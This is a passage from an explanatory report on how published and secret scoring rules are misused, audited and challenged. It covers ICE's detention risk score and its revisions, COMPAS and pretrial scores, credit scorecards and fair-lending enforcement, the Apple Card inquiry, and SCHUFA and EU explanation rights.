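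The university result matters for covert misuse because an operator can choose a proxy that has an innocent explanation. Suppose the director of the invented detention agency wants to hold more people of one nationality, and adds two points for anyone who needs an interpreter. The director can say that people who cannot read a hearing notice are more likely to miss the hearing, which may be true. Readers of the table would see the new item, but to judge it they would need to know how many people of each nationality need an interpreter and whether people who need one miss more hearings, and the table doesn't include either fact.

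Participants in the university version lacked similar information. They never saw an applicant's sex, and in each set of ten the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Nobody could reliably detect a bias from a difference of one person. An auditor with outcome data on thousands of applicants could calculate the gap between men and women without knowing which inputs the model used. The targeted summaries proposed by Blattner and colleagues also address this problem by focusing on the inputs that best predict which group a person belongs to.

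A warning can help people who would not find a bias themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions. When a display showed how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group, participants' decisions had less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. These decisions were only marginally fairer than those made with the AI's recommendations but no display. The researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning. In practice, someone would have to find the bias before warning people about it.

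### Professionals, rewards and personal stakes

Most of these participants were untrained, worked on a short task and lost nothing if they missed a fault. The evidence on whether trained people with more at stake do better is mixed. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. According to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), using the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

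In another study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters partly corrected a biased system. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, compared with 0.791 when recruiters chose from the recommended candidates and 0.813 when they searched without recommendations. Neither study tested professionals whose job was to look for faults in a rule. Research in which specialist teams search a language model for a hidden aim is closer to a real audit.

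A bonus and a clear warning do not guarantee that people will find a model's faults either. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study in which 42 people with work experience, mostly in decision-making roles, predicted hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £8. Their model was readable, with a chart for each input, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so that it predicted, for example, higher demand in strong winds. Participants knew that the model was imperfect, and a practice round showed them the true figures so that they could see its errors.

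Afterwards, they picked out the faulty part of a chart 33% of the time, about twice the 17% expected from guessing. Their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They had learned something useful about the model's weaknesses but still missed two thirds of the faults in the test. The bonus rewarded accurate predictions, not fault-finding, so a direct reward for each fault found might work better. Everyone had the charts, so the study cannot show how much being able to read the model helped.

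Kruschel and colleagues also gave some participants an AI assistant that could answer questions about the model, and gave the others a fixed set of written answers. The two groups performed about equally well, perhaps because participants made only modest use of either. The assistant was meant to help people interpret the charts, so the result provides little evidence about how well an AI system would find faults itself.

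A personal stake may make people more alert. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) tested whether people noticed skewed examples in the data used to train a system to recognise emotions in faces. According to Penn State, where the researchers worked, most participants noticed a bias only when the system made more mistakes about black people. Black participants were more likely to suspect a problem earlier, especially when the training data over-represented black people among the unhappy faces. They may have looked harder because the bias could affect them, or they may have known better what to look for. Either way, the most useful scrutiny of a published rule may come from the people it could harm, as in Olken's villages, where invitations to public meetings reduced the theft of wages but not of materials.

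These experiments measure how well a typical reader spots faults, but exposure may need only one reader who finds the fault and persuades others. If each reader independently had a 5% chance of finding it, at least one of 100 readers would find it more than 99% of the time. But the chances are not independent if every reader lacks the same information. None of the 83 people in the experiment by Correll and colleagues worked out a one-line rule they hadn't been shown. In the loan experiment, one participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and knew that the model might discriminate, but could not tell from the charts whether it did.

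## Risk scores in courts and immigration detention

The people in those experiments were shown a model, but outside the laboratory the operator usually decides who sees the procedure. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, kept the points behind its detention score secret for almost six years. ICE introduced the score, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012 to help officers decide whether to detain migrants or release them during deportation proceedings. By early 2013, it covered between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year.

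ICE's director told Congress that this rule-based system would improve "transparency and uniformity". Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the government also meant it to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) gave the first public account of how the system worked. Evans, a law professor, and Koulish, a political scientist, sued to get the rules, and they think the findings support ending immigration detention altogether. But the rules they describe come from the government's own files, which anyone can check in their public archive.

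### How points became a recommendation

An ICE officer worked through four parts in order:

1. **Special vulnerability.** The officer checked for 11 listed circumstances, such as serious illness, pregnancy, disability, sole care of a child, or having survived torture or trafficking.
2. **Mandatory detention.** The software checked whether the law required detention, using the person's immigration charges and any earlier removal order.
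3. **Public safety.** The software added points for criminal charges and convictions, and the officer added more for things like open warrants and suspected gang membership.
4. **Flight risk.** The officer asked about the person's home, family and immigration history. Warning signs added points and ties to the community subtracted them.

The last two parts each produced a level of low, medium or high. In the first version, public safety risk was low up to 4 points, medium from 5 to 11 and high at 12 or more. Flight risk was low at −5 or below, medium from −4 to 1 and high at 2 or more. The software then looked up the two levels in a grid, which gave one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond to go free, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which meant no recommendation.

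A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to give a written reason for departing from a recommendation. Someone held without bond could ask an immigration judge for release but often waited weeks for a hearing.

Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the rules in the files, with major revisions in January 2014 and February 2015. The table shows the grid for people who had no removal order and no special vulnerability, and whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

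| Flight risk | Public safety risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
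| Medium | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| High | Medium | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

The grid shows only part of the change, because ICE also altered the points and the cut-offs that put people in each row.

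### One man's score under two versions

Suppose the police stop a driver named Tomás for driving without a licence and hand him over to ICE. He has one traffic conviction, from three years ago. He has lived at the same address for two years with his wife and their daughter, who is a US citizen, and he has valid government identification.

| Item | From 2012 | From January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic charge that led to his arrest | 2 | 2 |
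| Traffic conviction less than five years old | 2 | 2 |
| **Public safety total** | **4 (low)** | **4 (medium)** |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 | −3 |
| Child who is a US citizen | −2 | −3 |
| Valid government identification | −1 | −1 |
| **Flight risk total** | **−5 (low)** | **−10 (low)** |
| **Recommendation** | **Release** | **Supervisor decides** |

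The new version gave Tomás more credit for his family and home but no longer recommended releasing him. ICE had lowered the maximum score for "low" public safety risk from four points to three, so the same two traffic offences now made him a medium risk.

A supervisor had the last word under both versions, but only the first version required a supervisor who wanted to hold Tomás to override a recommendation and explain why. Under the second, anyone who later searched the records for overrides would find nothing unusual about his case.

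The 2014 revision made some rules harsher and others more lenient. ICE raised the points for a recent conviction for possessing drugs other than marijuana from two to four, which was enough to rule out a release recommendation. But it reduced the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and it began recommending release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk.

The 2015 revision removed most of the usual signs of flight risk and replaced them with immigration dates. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 added 14 points, and nine points were enough for a high flight risk rating. ICE also stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, so Tomás would again have been rated a low risk to public safety. If he had entered in 2013, the software would have recommended release. A man with the same home and family circumstances who had entered in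 March 2014 would have scored at least 10 for flight risk, and a supervisor would have decided his case.

### Changing the score to match the detentions

In February 2013, soon after the national launch, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. They released 10% of people, although the score recommended release for only 0.8%. They also held 76% without bond, compared with the 47% it recommended. (These figures include people whom the law required ICE to detain.)

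Local policy accounted for many of the overrides. Some field offices detained everyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In about 30% of cases involving drunk driving, supervisors rejected a recommendation that allowed bond and held the person without bond.

In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its offices that it was bringing the scoring closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated", rather than telling them to follow the score more closely. It expected fewer overrides as a result. *The Human Factor* (2021), a study of officers who disagreed with the score, also describes how their dissent contributed to more punitive versions of it.

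An agency might sensibly revise a score because experienced staff keep disagreeing with it, but to show that the change made the score a better measure of risk, ICE would need evidence about what happened to the people it released. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the points and the changes, and received none. Such evidence may have existed, because ICE's formal assurance that it had released all its documents covered only a few other subjects.

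ICE rebuilt the score in 2015 for a different reason, to match new deportation priorities that President Obama had publicly announced, which included recent arrivals. But few people outside ICE could have known that "high flight risk" now mostly meant a recent date of entry. Even supervisors saw only the risk level on their summary screen unless they opened the details.

This matters legally because the US Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent danger or flight. Evans and Koulish conclude that the revised score recommended unconstitutional detention for hundreds of thousands of people, but that figure depends on accepting their legal argument. The evidence that ICE used "risk" to mean something other than danger or flight is stronger, because the agency's own guide to the 2015 changes lists each deportation priority beside the recommendation it would usually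 produce.

Once they had the rules, Evans and Koulish could also spot inconsistencies that no single case would have revealed. When ICE used the public safety score to help decide whether to detain someone, a drunk-driving charge added seven points, as many as intentional homicide. When ICE used the score to decide how secure a detainee's accommodation should be, it counted the charge at its ordinary severity, initially worth two points. It is hard to see why someone with the same charge would be so much more dangerous outside detention than inside it.

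Evans and Koulish also found what looks like an honest mistake. The software treated people facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not made that a ground for it. They think the error may have affected thousands of people. Detainees and their lawyers could not easily have caught it, because ICE did not show them the score. Immigration judges did not see the score either.

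The rules could not show whether officers had entered the facts fairly. By 2015, suspected gang membership added nine points, enough by itself to trigger a recommendation of detention without bond. An officer could record a suspicion of membership on the word of an untested informant. In one training example, a man had been close to a gang as a teenager but had since distanced himself from it. Officers were taught to score him as a member.

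### Four years of requests and lawsuits

Koulish and a colleague had already used public records law to get printouts of individual results from ICE's Baltimore office, which showed the parts of the score but not the points. In autumn 2014, Evans, Koulish and three other researchers filed five more requests for the rules, training materials and national data.

That November, the agency replied that it had "no records responsive" to the requests for the scoring rules and the mandatory detention check, although it had already described the tool to Congress and the press. After a series of appeals, a law firm took the researchers' case for free and sued in February 2016. The two sides settled on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump first took office. The researchers then had to challenge the agency's compliance with the settlement, and the last documents arrived in May 2018.

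They eventually received more than 1,700 pages, along with summary results for 1.4 million assessments and detailed results for 2,500. By then, more than four years had passed since the first major revision, and they did not publish their analysis until 2020.

The score's simplicity made the documents much more useful when they came, though it didn't shorten the wait. Evans and Koulish could reconstruct the rules from memos, manuals and a spreadsheet of points, and compare successive versions. If ICE had used a large machine-learning model, the researchers would have needed the model itself or a great deal of data to do the same.

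### The end of the release recommendation

The documents were out of date when they arrived, because ICE had removed the score's ability to recommend release in mid-2017. After that, even someone rated low risk on both measures could at best be referred to a supervisor. Reuters reported the change about a year later, in June 2018, and also found that detention of people with no criminal history had tripled.

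The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) found out what was happening locally from outcome data. It had asked ICE for records and, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, had to sue to get them. The data appear in NYCLU's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2020), the complaint that opened a class action against ICE's New York office. Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people whom the score rated low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released 3%. (A later press statement gives 4%, but the complaint also says that the office detained about 97% of this group.)

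The complaint attributes the fall in New York releases to two changes that happened at about the same time: the new version of the score and an unwritten local policy of releasing almost nobody. The New York figures don't show how much each contributed. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) uses the sudden change in the score to isolate its effect. Removing the release recommendation cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the score to order a release. Releases fell much more steeply in New York, which suggests that the local policy mattered too.

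The people ICE arrested in New York seem to have become less dangerous, which makes a low release rate harder to justify. People without criminal convictions made up 36% of arrests in 2019, up from 13% in 2016. Immigration judges later granted about 40% of the bond requests they heard from detainees.

### What the New York court case changed

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed the case, *Velesaca v. Decker*, in February 2020. The court soon issued a preliminary injunction ordering the New York office to abandon the policy and assess each person individually, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs returned to court later that year. They alleged that ICE had kept using the altered score, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

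The two sides settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), ICE agreed to consider release in every case, document each assessment and train its officers. It also had to send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so they would no longer need to sue for the data.

Those reports showed very little had changed. Newsday gives the figures Judge Alvin Hellerstein cited in 2025. They cover everyone in the affected group, not only people rated low risk.

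| Period | Released | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Less than 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025, after the settlement | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The most recent figures were lower still. In a March 2025 motion described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody since January 2024. Hellerstein found that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way" and ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan. He also extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

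In terms of the five conditions, the finding had reached someone with the power to act, and he acted. But the officials responsible apparently did not expect a court order to harm them much. They knew that the plaintiffs' lawyers would see their figures under the settlement, and this did not deter them.

National policy then changed. A memo of 8 July 2025, quoted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants*, treats everyone who entered the country without formal admission as subject to mandatory detention, with release only through a special form of parole. A score that advises on discretionary release therefore has almost no role in these people's cases.

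ICE publicly confirmed the new guidance after the press reported it, according to CBS News. Publicity did not stop the government from adopting the policy, but it made the policy easier to challenge in court. By September 2026, hundreds of federal judges had ruled against it, and Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, expected that the Supreme Court might have the final say. The hidden change of 2017 had taken nearly three years to produce a single injunction in one city. The response to the 2025 policy was faster partly because it affected many more people, but also because lawyers knew from the start what they were challenging.

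### COMPAS, a secret score audited from outside

Criminal courts offer a comparison between secret and published scores. COMPAS, the proprietary score that Rudin criticises, belonged to a company then called Northpointe, but Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica still audited it in *Machine Bias* (2016). They used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Researchers have since used the resulting COMPAS dataset to test auditing methods.

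Both kinds of error in COMPAS's ratings worked against black defendants. Among defendants who were not charged again, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that the score was fair because defendants with the same rating were charged again at similar rates in both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were charged again. Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova proved that when one group has a higher rate of new charges, an imperfect score whose ratings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In Broward County,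 about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were charged again.

The audit exposed a disparity without access to the model, but it couldn't show why the disparity existed or whether anyone had intended it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the same data. They argued that ProPublica had misjudged how the score depended on age, and that age and criminal history might account for much of the apparent effect of race. Anyone could have settled that question by reading the formula if it had been published.

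They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. Data-entry errors might have caused the low scores, or other inputs might have offset the records, but outsiders could not tell which. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had a similar problem with his own score. After a parole board refused to release him, he found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the weights were secret.

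COMPAS's formula stayed secret despite the controversy. Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep using COMPAS in sentencing. The court required a written warning about the score's limits, including the secrecy of its formula, and said that the score must not determine the sentence.

### Published scores and the judges who override them

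The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, takes the opposite approach. Its developer, a foundation now called Arnold Ventures, publishes all nine factors and their weights. For example, the score for the risk of missing a court date adds one point for a pending charge and one for any previous conviction. One missed court date in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and any older missed date adds one. A defendant who knows their own record can check the total, as Marta could with the invented detention score.

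Each court system chooses its own table for turning scores into recommendations, so two counties can recommend different conditions for defendants with identical scores. Readers need both the published points and the local table to know how strict a system is.

Judges can also ignore the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge was given the score only in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

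A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only slightly and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar, moderate scores, a disparity that reading the score would not have revealed.

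Judges sometimes override a risk score because they are considering something it doesn't measure, not out of prejudice or stubbornness. Virginia uses a points-based score in sentencing people convicted of certain non-violent crimes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but used the scores less over time. The score measured only risk, but the judges also considered blame. They often departed from the score to show leniency to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have traditionally considered less blameworthy.

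All these overrides were lawful, and none of the studies uncovered covert misuse like ICE's. But the studies show how much discretion remains after a court adopts a readable score, and that researchers can track how it is used if the recommendation stays fixed and someone records the final decision. Albright could compare judges' decisions with the default because Kentucky had written the default into law. ICE's records similarly showed supervisors overriding a quarter of the recommendations in 2013, until the agency rewrote the score to match their decisions.

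## Credit scoring

Lenders judged applicants by written rules long before courts used risk scores, and one of the most influential of these rules openly discriminated by race. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US agency created in 1934, insured lenders against losses on home loans. Its staff used the *Underwriting Manual* (1938) to decide which loans qualified. According to the title page, anyone could buy the manual from the government for 30 cents.

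The FHA's Underwriting Manual instructed valuers to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a property, on the assumption that mixed neighbourhoods lost value. It also recommended deed restrictions barring all but the intended race from living in a property, according to Trinity College's notes on the text, *FHA Underwriting Manual*.

In autumn 1938 the FHA turned down four black applicants in Queens, New York, without explanation. Glass's *March 25, 1939* describes one as a schoolteacher with substantial savings and another as a beauty shop owner who earned $2,400 a year and wanted a $3,700 house. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, took months to obtain the manual and find the reason, although it had been on sale all along. A newspaper published extracts in March 1939.

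Black newspapers across the country protested, but the FHA kept its explicit references to race until 1947, and Congress did not outlaw racial segregation in housing until 1968. Readers had found and understood the rule, but nobody with the power to stop the FHA was willing to, because the law allowed what it was doing. The manual also shows why conscience can't be relied on as a deterrent, since the FHA evidently felt no need to hide a racial rule that it thought was sound business.

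### How a scorecard produces reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added race and other traits and gave refused applicants a right to know the reasons. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give the specific reasons they actually used. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

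Scorecards make this fairly easy. Suppose a lender requires 170 points and an applicant, Ana, scores 115. The lender compares her points on each item with an average.

| Item | Ana's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 58 | 62 |
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 40 | 28 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 35 | 40 |
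| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| **Total** | **115** | **175** | **174** |

The main reasons are the items on which Ana falls furthest below the average. Compared with applicants who just passed, she loses 25 points for her use of card limits and 18 for missed payments. Compared with all applicants, she loses 22 for missed payments and 20 for the age of her oldest account. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison and recommends giving no more than four reasons. A lender that gave only two reasons could therefore choose between two accurate lists, which is a small example of the freedom Weller warned about.

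The notice helps Ana if the lender has made a mistake. If she has never missed a payment, she knows which entry to dispute. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

She learns much less about discrimination. The notice doesn't include the weights, and the lender can list "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against her. She also can't see how the lender treated anyone else. If the lender had added an item because it would exclude one ethnic group, each member of that group would receive a truthful, ordinary-looking notice naming the item. The loan experiment with women's colleges suggests that few recipients would suspect a proxy feature even if they saw its weight.

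### Mortgage data, testers and examiners

Finding discrimination against a group requires comparing many applicants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made this possible for home loans by requiring lenders to report where they lent. In 1988 Bill Dedman of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used such data to report, in *The Color of Money*, that Atlanta's banks and savings institutions made about five times as many loans in white neighbourhoods as in black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The next year Congress required lenders to report each applicant's race, sex and income as well. The Justice Department began examining the files of Atlanta lenders, and in 1992 one of them, Decatur Federal, agreed to pay $1 million to 48 black applicants it had turned down.

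The reporters needed no access to any lender's rules, but their figures might have reflected differences in the two groups' debts or credit history rather than discrimination. Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested this in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996) by asking lenders for the missing details. Lenders had turned down 28% of black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. The added details accounted for all but about eight points of the 18-point gap.

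The same dispute arose again in 2021, when the news organisation The Markup analysed more than two million mortgage applications and reported that lenders were 80% more likely to turn down black applicants than similar white ones. Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the government collects but removes from the public data to protect privacy. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists with access to the confidential data, found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that applicants' finances explained most of the disparity. The remaining gap was one or two percentage points, some of which probably reflected risks the economists couldn't observe. Public outcome data gave reasonable grounds to suspect bias, but researchers needed auditor access to find out how much of that suspicion was justified.

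Outcome data cover only people who apply. To see how lenders treat people before they apply, investigators use paired testing, in which two people with similar finances but different racial backgrounds ask the same lender about a loan. Testers usually stop before submitting a formal application, because lying on one is illegal, so the method can reveal bias among staff but not in a credit score.

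Testing helped to expose covert misuse at BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sent testers to several branches and alleged that staff had treated black testers less favourably than white ones. The bureau also had a recording of a 2012 internal meeting. According to its 2016 announcement, the recording revealed a policy of rejecting minority applicants more quickly than others and not offering them help that might have got them a loan. This policy would not have appeared in any scorecard. The bank agreed to a $10.6 million settlement in 2016.

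Examiners with access to a lender's files have also found problems in how people use discretion alongside credit scores. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, a car-loan company, of overcharging more than 235,000 minority borrowers. Ally set a rate based on each borrower's credit, then let car dealers add to it. The regulators alleged that dealers added more for black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and Ally settled for $98 million. Lenders generally may not record race on car loans, which makes discrimination harder to prove. The regulators had to estimate race from names and addresses, and critics disputed the results.

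### What the Federal Reserve found in 2007

Because lenders don't record race for most loans, nobody outside government could easily compare credit scores between racial groups. The Federal Reserve made that comparison in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) by matching about 300,000 people's credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. It ranked everyone's score from 0 to 100. The average rank was about 26 for black people, 38 for Hispanic people, 54 for non-Hispanic white people and 55 for Asian people.

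To test whether scores used credit history as a stand-in for race, the researchers built their own model and compared versions of it. An input that is partly a proxy for race loses weight when the model is estimated without race's influence. The weights hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the inputs were not proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, though some were limited proxies for age. Recent immigrants also received lower scores than their later repayments justified, apparently because their short credit histories resembled those of young people.

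On average, black borrowers fell behind more often than their scores predicted. These findings do not explain why the groups' finances differ, and a lawful score can perpetuate the effects of past discrimination. Payday lenders, for example, often report unpaid loans but not repaid ones, so borrowing from them can lower a customer's score but seldom raises it. The study tested a model of credit history rather than how particular lenders used the scores, so it could not have detected a policy like the one alleged at BancorpSouth.

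### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple said something similar had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days. But customer service staff could not tell the entrepreneur how the algorithm worked, and many people concluded that it discriminated against women.

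The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021, 16 months after the first complaint. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and analysed nearly 400,000 New York applications. It used regression to compare men and women with similar finances and found that they had received similar results. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination, and none that a neutral policy had unlawfully disadvantaged women.

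The bank could give the regulator lawful reasons for every decision that people had complained about. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. But federal law requires lenders to give applicants reasons only for refusals, so the many complainants who had been accepted with low limits or high interest rates had no right to an explanation.

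Secrecy had led people to suspect a lawful system of discrimination. After the complaints, the bank dropped its six-month wait before customers could request a higher limit, and Apple published a general explanation of the credit criteria online. The public still had to trust the regulator on whether the system discriminated against women, because the report doesn't give the regression results or the size of any remaining difference between men and women.

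The same department's routine examinations of other lenders in the previous year did find faults, including poor fair-lending training, weak safeguards for outside companies involved in loans, and too much discretion for staff who assessed applications.

### Less enforcement against unexplained disparities

Until recently, US regulators could use a statistical disparity against a lender without proving that anyone intended it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The case against Ally relied on this doctrine.

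On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The bureau reads the statutory phrase "on the basis of" as not covering an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). The rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from applying because of race or sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several recent moves by the Trump administration to reduce fair-lending supervision.

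Intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, remains illegal. But a regulator who finds a large gap must now look for proof of intent, such as emails or a recording like the one from BancorpSouth. This weakens the fourth of the five conditions, because evidence of a gap is now less likely to lead to a penalty. The change most benefits lenders who hide a discriminatory motive behind a plausible input.

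The change may not be permanent or complete. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under a separate housing law in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives individuals a stronger right to ask how a score works. The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She asked for the logic behind the check, and Dun & Bradstreet, which had supplied it, cited trade secrecy. The Vienna court that heard the dispute noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet eventually gave her suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

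The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but the company could tell the applicant how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the applicant may see. The ruling thus gives the applicant an explanation and lets a regulator or court check it, and the contradiction in Vienna shows why that check is needed.

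In Germany most of the argument has been about SCHUFA, a credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people. Its older scores used more than 250 criteria in six versions for different industries, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who asked for his data and received a table of unexplained percentages. In reports to the same bank, his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%.

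In March 2026 SCHUFA launched a much simpler score that ranges from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. People can look up how many points each criterion is worth and add up their own total, so they can now question choices that SCHUFA used to hide.

A woman who has just moved to Germany and has a new home, bank account and credit card gets none of the 94 points available for time at an address, the 81 for an old credit card or the 69 for an old bank contract. That puts her 244 points behind someone who has had all three for 20 years. A person who settled an unpaid debt two years ago loses only 112 points, getting 152 instead of 264. The published points show a heavy penalty for being young or newly arrived, two groups whose credit histories the Federal Reserve had found to be alike. Long histories may well predict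 repayment, but the published points don't include the evidence.

Many consumers have objected to these features. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from March to May 2026. A 22-year-old felt penalised for his age, and a man with €300,000 in available funds and no debts could not understand his score of 695. Some people still couldn't work out why their rating had fallen when the system changed, and SCHUFA gave them only general replies. The federation selected striking cases, which don't show how common these problems are.

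Lenders may be using a different score from the one their customers can read. SCHUFA reports that only about 25% of the companies that bought its industry scores have switched to the new score. It expects about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026 and is giving companies until the end of 2028. Until then, a person can add up the points correctly and still be turned down because of one of the old scores.

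The law is also changing. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings that had required SCHUFA to disclose more about its old scores, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court sent four cases back to a court in Dresden. Under the new decisions, a person can demand a detailed explanation only after a score has noticeably affected a contract. But if a refusal closely follows the delivery of a score, courts will presume the score caused it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes that presumption but objects that the court has prevented people from examining a score before it harms them.

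A new section of Germany's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, may give people some of that access. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) requires those who produce scores to disclose, on request, the criteria, the weights of the most influential ones and the recipients. It also bans the use of age, sex, names and address data, which may stop SCHUFA from awarding points for time at an address. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by Germany's data protection authorities, the section applies directly only to automated decisions, but companies should still consider its limits when justifying their use of data in other cases.

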